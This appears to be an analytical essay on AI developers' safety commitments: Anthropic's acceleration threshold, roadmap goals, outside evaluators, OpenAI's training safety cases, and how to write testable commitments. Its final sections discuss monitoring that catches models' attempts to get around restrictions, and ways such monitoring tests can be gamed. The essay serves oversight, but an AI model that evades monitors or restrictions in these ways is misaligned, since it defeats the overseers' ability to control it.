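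After reading the October prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, except by admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else to do the same, which counts against that sceptical prediction.

The delay is still small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic progresses at twice its old pace, it makes two years' progress at the old pace in one year. Even if all progress had stopped for the six weeks, it would have made about 1.8 years' worth (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The delay affected only the pre-training of one model, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

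Another measure addresses the acceleration more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable AI. Since the company finished three unreleased models in about four months, two weeks could be a noticeable share of the time between models. But Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so his company has adopted less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. That makes sense as an experiment if the company later extends the period.

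It isn't clear how much the threshold contributed to the delay. Amodei's stated reason would have justified the delay equally well if Anthropic had never met the threshold. If the determination caused the delay, saying so would have shown that the policy can still change what the company does.

### The critics' response

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement, or AI that can build its own successors. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf among the signatories. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that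 self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

The prospectus gives this charge some support. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic could consistently reply that a technology can be both dangerous and necessary for staying in business, but it has still told investors that its success depends on further automating AI research, which its own threshold identifies as dangerous.

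It also makes the November 10 announcement harder to interpret, because the admission that Anthropic had met the threshold did not clearly hurt the company. The admission may have worried some investors and attracted others, and securities law gave Anthropic a reason to make it anyway. Anthropic might therefore have disclosed this even if the company did not care much about its safety policy. The offering raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so the disclosure evidently did not deter too many buyers.

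### Expectation or doctrine

Anthropic believed that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, and it held this belief largely as an expectation. It stated a number in advance, let METR examine data that few outsiders had seen, and gave up the belief within three months of defending it in August. To protect the belief, Anthropic could have refused METR access. It could also have pointed out that METR's estimate of 1.9 was below 2, that the benchmarks covered only tidy tasks, or that no current model met the test.

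The July revision is the main evidence on the other side. Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in two ways when it was already close to meeting it, and one of the changes excluded a kind of AI-driven progress that had previously counted. McCandlish says that the company started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so it had some idea that the threshold might soon matter. The revision looks less like an attempt to avoid the threshold because Anthropic declared the new version met four months later, but it may still have delayed the declaration. If Anthropic published its estimates under both wordings, readers could see whether the April version would have required an earlier one.

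Under the new policy, admitting that it had met the threshold had only modest consequences for Anthropic, which affects how much credit the declaration deserves. This fits the concern Williams and Freund reported, that the old policy's penalties discouraged such admissions. It also means that November was not a hard test of whether Anthropic would accept a finding with serious consequences.

The belief that Anthropic can acceptably continue at the faster pace looks much more like a doctrine. The company continued when the pace seemed to be below the threshold, and it continued with more precautions after deciding that it had met the threshold. It did not state any speed-up, failed precaution or late discovery that would have led it to a different conclusion. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently,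 we would stop". He did not say what would make him believe differently.

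## Writing a commitment that evidence could overturn

Amodei's promise to stop would be testable if he named the evidence that could change his mind. A testable commitment has several parts, each with a drawback. The developer should state its belief separately from its promise, name the result that would refute the belief, and set a date. The commitment also needs a judge who doesn't answer to the company, a default consequence for unclear results, a delay before any change takes effect, and a public log.

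### What preregistration achieves in science

Some scientists do something similar when they preregister a study. They publish the hypothesis, the main measure and the planned analysis before seeing the data. This makes it harder to try several measures and report only the one that came out well.

Preregistration seems to make trials much less likely to find a benefit. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began registering such trials publicly, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

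In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which a journal accepts before the researchers have results. The reported results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

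But a published plan does little if nobody compares it with the results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58, they found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter, but the journals published only 23 of those letters. An AI developer has even more reason to depart from its plan, since a bad result may delay a product. It therefore needs a checker who can publish corrections without the developer's permission.

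### Stating the belief and the result that would refute it

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of public goals that accompanies its policy, shows why the belief behind a commitment needs its own sentence. One goal was for the company to get better at finding ways past its weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic explains in *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and withdrawn goals, that this could help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers with large teams.

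Anthropic promised to build a method that beats the bounty participants, in the belief that such a method would help it prepare for a hostile state. It could keep the promise without learning whether the belief is true. To test the belief, Anthropic could give a well-funded outside team three months to attack the filters, and say beforehand that a serious attack its own method had missed would count against the belief. The drawback is that the company could then keep every promise and still have to admit publicly that it was wrong.

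The hardest choice is how precisely to specify the result that would refute the commitment. A precise test can go out of date within months, as the quick biology tests did, while a vague one lasts longer mostly because no result could contradict it.

Anthropic's goal avoids part of this problem because it compares Anthropic's method with people instead of setting a fixed score. When Anthropic improves its filters, the task gets harder for both the method and the people. But the comparison depends on how hard the people try, so Anthropic could make the goal easier to meet by offering them smaller rewards.

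A developer can also put its numbers in an annex that it must review every year. The hypothetical developer might promise to have outsiders attack its filter before every release, and specify the two hundred hours in the annex. The old figure would stay in force until the developer published a new one, so the developer would gain nothing by forgetting a review. But each review would give the developer a chance to loosen the test. It may also have to pay for a test that everyone knows is outdated, and it shouldn't treat passing that test as proof of safety.

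Precise tests are also expensive, which matters most to small companies. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and has separate measures for frontier models.

### Dates, confidence and the roadmap's record

In February 2026, Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027 for the red-teaming goal and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It now says it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. It built an automated system that looks for ways past its filters, and compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11.

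The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of filters, which makes 24 pairings. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is an impressive result, but the comparison left out chemical weapons, which the goal also covered. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't explain the omission, how it scored the submissions, or whether engineers had tuned the system on those eight questions, which would have given the system an unfair advantage. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, and it had a reason to want a pass, because its policy requires better internal red-teaming at the AI research threshold, which it said it had met five weeks later. It plans to publish a longer account, which could settle these questions.

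The goals that Anthropic has completed or withdrawn since February have had mixed results.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | High | Finished March 29; Anthropic set no further goal |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1 | High | Done by April 2 |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | May 15, later September 30 | None given | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
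| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30 | None given | Built |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1 | None given | Anthropic recorded completion on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave | October 1 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired October 19, partly unmet |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, by Anthropic's own judgement |

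Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic moved it, explaining that it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. It documented that revision fairly well. It handled the alignment goal, about upholding the constitution, less well. The target date passed on October 1, and Anthropic added nothing to the roadmap's log until October 19, when it retired the goal. It admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

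Dropping a useless check is sensible, but a check may find nothing because the data are clean or because it can't detect problems. Anthropic could have planted some bad examples to find out which.

The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal. Anthropic had written in it that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then, including systematic alignment audits. When it declared in November that its AI research threshold had been met, the alignment goal was gone, and the goals on monitoring its own AI development and automating investigations of attacks were not due until January. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing dates and keeping a log, without which readers could not see this.

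Words such as "moderate confidence" make the record harder to judge. If Anthropic had said that it was 70 percent confident in each of ten goals, meeting six or eight would fit its forecast. If that forecast were accurate and the goals were independent, Anthropic would meet three or fewer only about 1 percent of the time, so such a result would show that it had been overconfident. But a company might set easy goals to protect its score, so readers would also have to judge how ambitious the goals were.

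A deadline can also force a decision without testing any claim. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic is due to publish either a framework of policies that governments could use to target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. It can miss this goal only by publishing neither. This helps prevent the goal from being quietly dropped, but even a framework published on time wouldn't commit Anthropic to any particular pace.

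### A judge who does not answer to the company

A good judge can see the relevant evidence, can publish an unfavourable answer without the company's permission, and does not depend on the company's goodwill. Working with such a judge takes staff time and puts the company's secrets at some risk. The closest arrangement AI developers have tried is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems.

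Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

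Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

OpenAI's agreements of November 16, whose terms thezvi quotes for each group, are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will examine the models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes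 it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach until the company fired him. He called Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

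OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if it gave a date for the wider access. The present agreements can still produce unwelcome findings, but, as thezvi points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so even a judge with excellent access can't help much on that question.

Both companies also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no payment. A shared body could assign evaluators instead. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. The companies would presumably still have influence over it, but none would have to pick its own evaluators.

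### A default for unclear results

If a commitment covers only clear passes and clear failures, the company can choose how to respond to unclear results, which in biology have been most of the evidence. The commitment should therefore specify whether work continues or stops while a result is unclear. Stopping is safer, but false alarms would then halt work, which gives staff a reason to make the tests less sensitive.

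Under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for frontier training, a reinforcement learning run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. Stopping would no longer depend on someone being willing to order it, as it did in August.

The proposal also changes when a developer must make its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment. OpenAI would require them during training, which makes sense after the July breach. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

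卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review each safety case. Someone other than the case's writers looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report. The team training the model has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run.

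The veto makes stopping the default when the leaders disagree. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50 percent chance of recognising a dangerous run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same misleading document, that chance could be as low as 50 percent, which is why the dissent report matters. But all three leaders work for OpenAI and have reasons to want the run to continue.

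OpenAI said in September that it was already putting the guidelines into practice, and confirmed in November that it had introduced safety cases. Outsiders could judge these measures better if OpenAI published how many runs its leaders had stopped and the main objections in the dissent reports. thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

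### Delaying changes and keeping a log

A developer can get around all of these parts by rewriting the commitment when it expects a bad result. A delay between publishing a change and applying it makes this much harder. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic's July 8 change to its AI research threshold would not have taken effect until October 6, so the August Risk Report would have had to use the old wording.

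The drawback is that a mistaken rule stays in force for another three months. A developer might exempt changes that make a commitment stricter, but some changes are stricter in one way and looser in another, as with Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. It is simpler to apply both versions during the delay and follow the stricter one wherever they differ.

The log should record every change, missed date and test, including abandoned tests. It should keep the old wording, as Anthropic's archive of goals does, so that readers can compare the versions themselves. A complete log makes an honest company look worse than a secretive one, and some entries could help attackers. The developer can withhold the details that could help attackers, but should still disclose that the entry exists and let the outside judge read it.

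### Redrafting a vague promise

A company might write, "We will pause if risks become unacceptable." Nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because the company itself decides what is unacceptable. The testable version below, with invented numbers, covers the risk that the company's models get around its restrictions without anyone noticing.

> We believe that our monitoring catches at least 90 percent of our models' attempts to get around our restrictions. In March, June, September and December 2027, an assessor we did not choose will stage 200 such attempts in our systems, without telling us when or how. If we catch 180 or more, we may continue training. If we catch fewer than 170, our belief is false, and within 24 hours we will pause every training run that uses more than a tenth of our computing power. We will resume only after we catch at least 180 of 200 new attempts. If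 we catch 170 to 179, or the assessor has not reported by the end of the month, we will pause our largest run until a repeat test gives a clear result. The assessor decides what counts as a catch and will publish the result within 14 days. We will log every test, including any we or the assessor abandon. We will publish any change to this commitment, with our reasons, 90 days before it takes effect.

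If the attempts are independent, monitoring that really catches 95 percent of them would almost always pass. Monitoring that catches only 80 percent would catch fewer than 170 about 95 percent of the time, so the test is fairly severe. Monitoring that catches exactly 90 percent would get an unclear result a little over 40 percent of the time, causing unwarranted pauses. The company could make these pauses rarer by paying for more attempts or building better monitoring.

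The new version is much narrower than the original sentence, which covered every risk. The company would need similar paragraphs for weapons advice and theft. It could keep the original sentence for dangers nobody has thought of, as long as it doesn't cite that sentence as evidence of restraint.

A company could still evade the new version by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. If each used 9 percent of the company's computing power, they would all fall below the limit and could continue after a failed test. The commitment could close this gap by adding together all runs that contribute to the same model, but the company might then dispute which runs contribute.

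The company could also tune its monitoring to recognise the assessor's staged attempts. After a few rounds, the monitoring might catch 195 of 200 staged attempts and still miss most real ones. To guard against this, the assessor could stage attempts in new ways each time and search a random sample of the company's records for real attempts that the monitoring had missed. If the assessor found many, the company should have to treat the test as failed, whatever the score.
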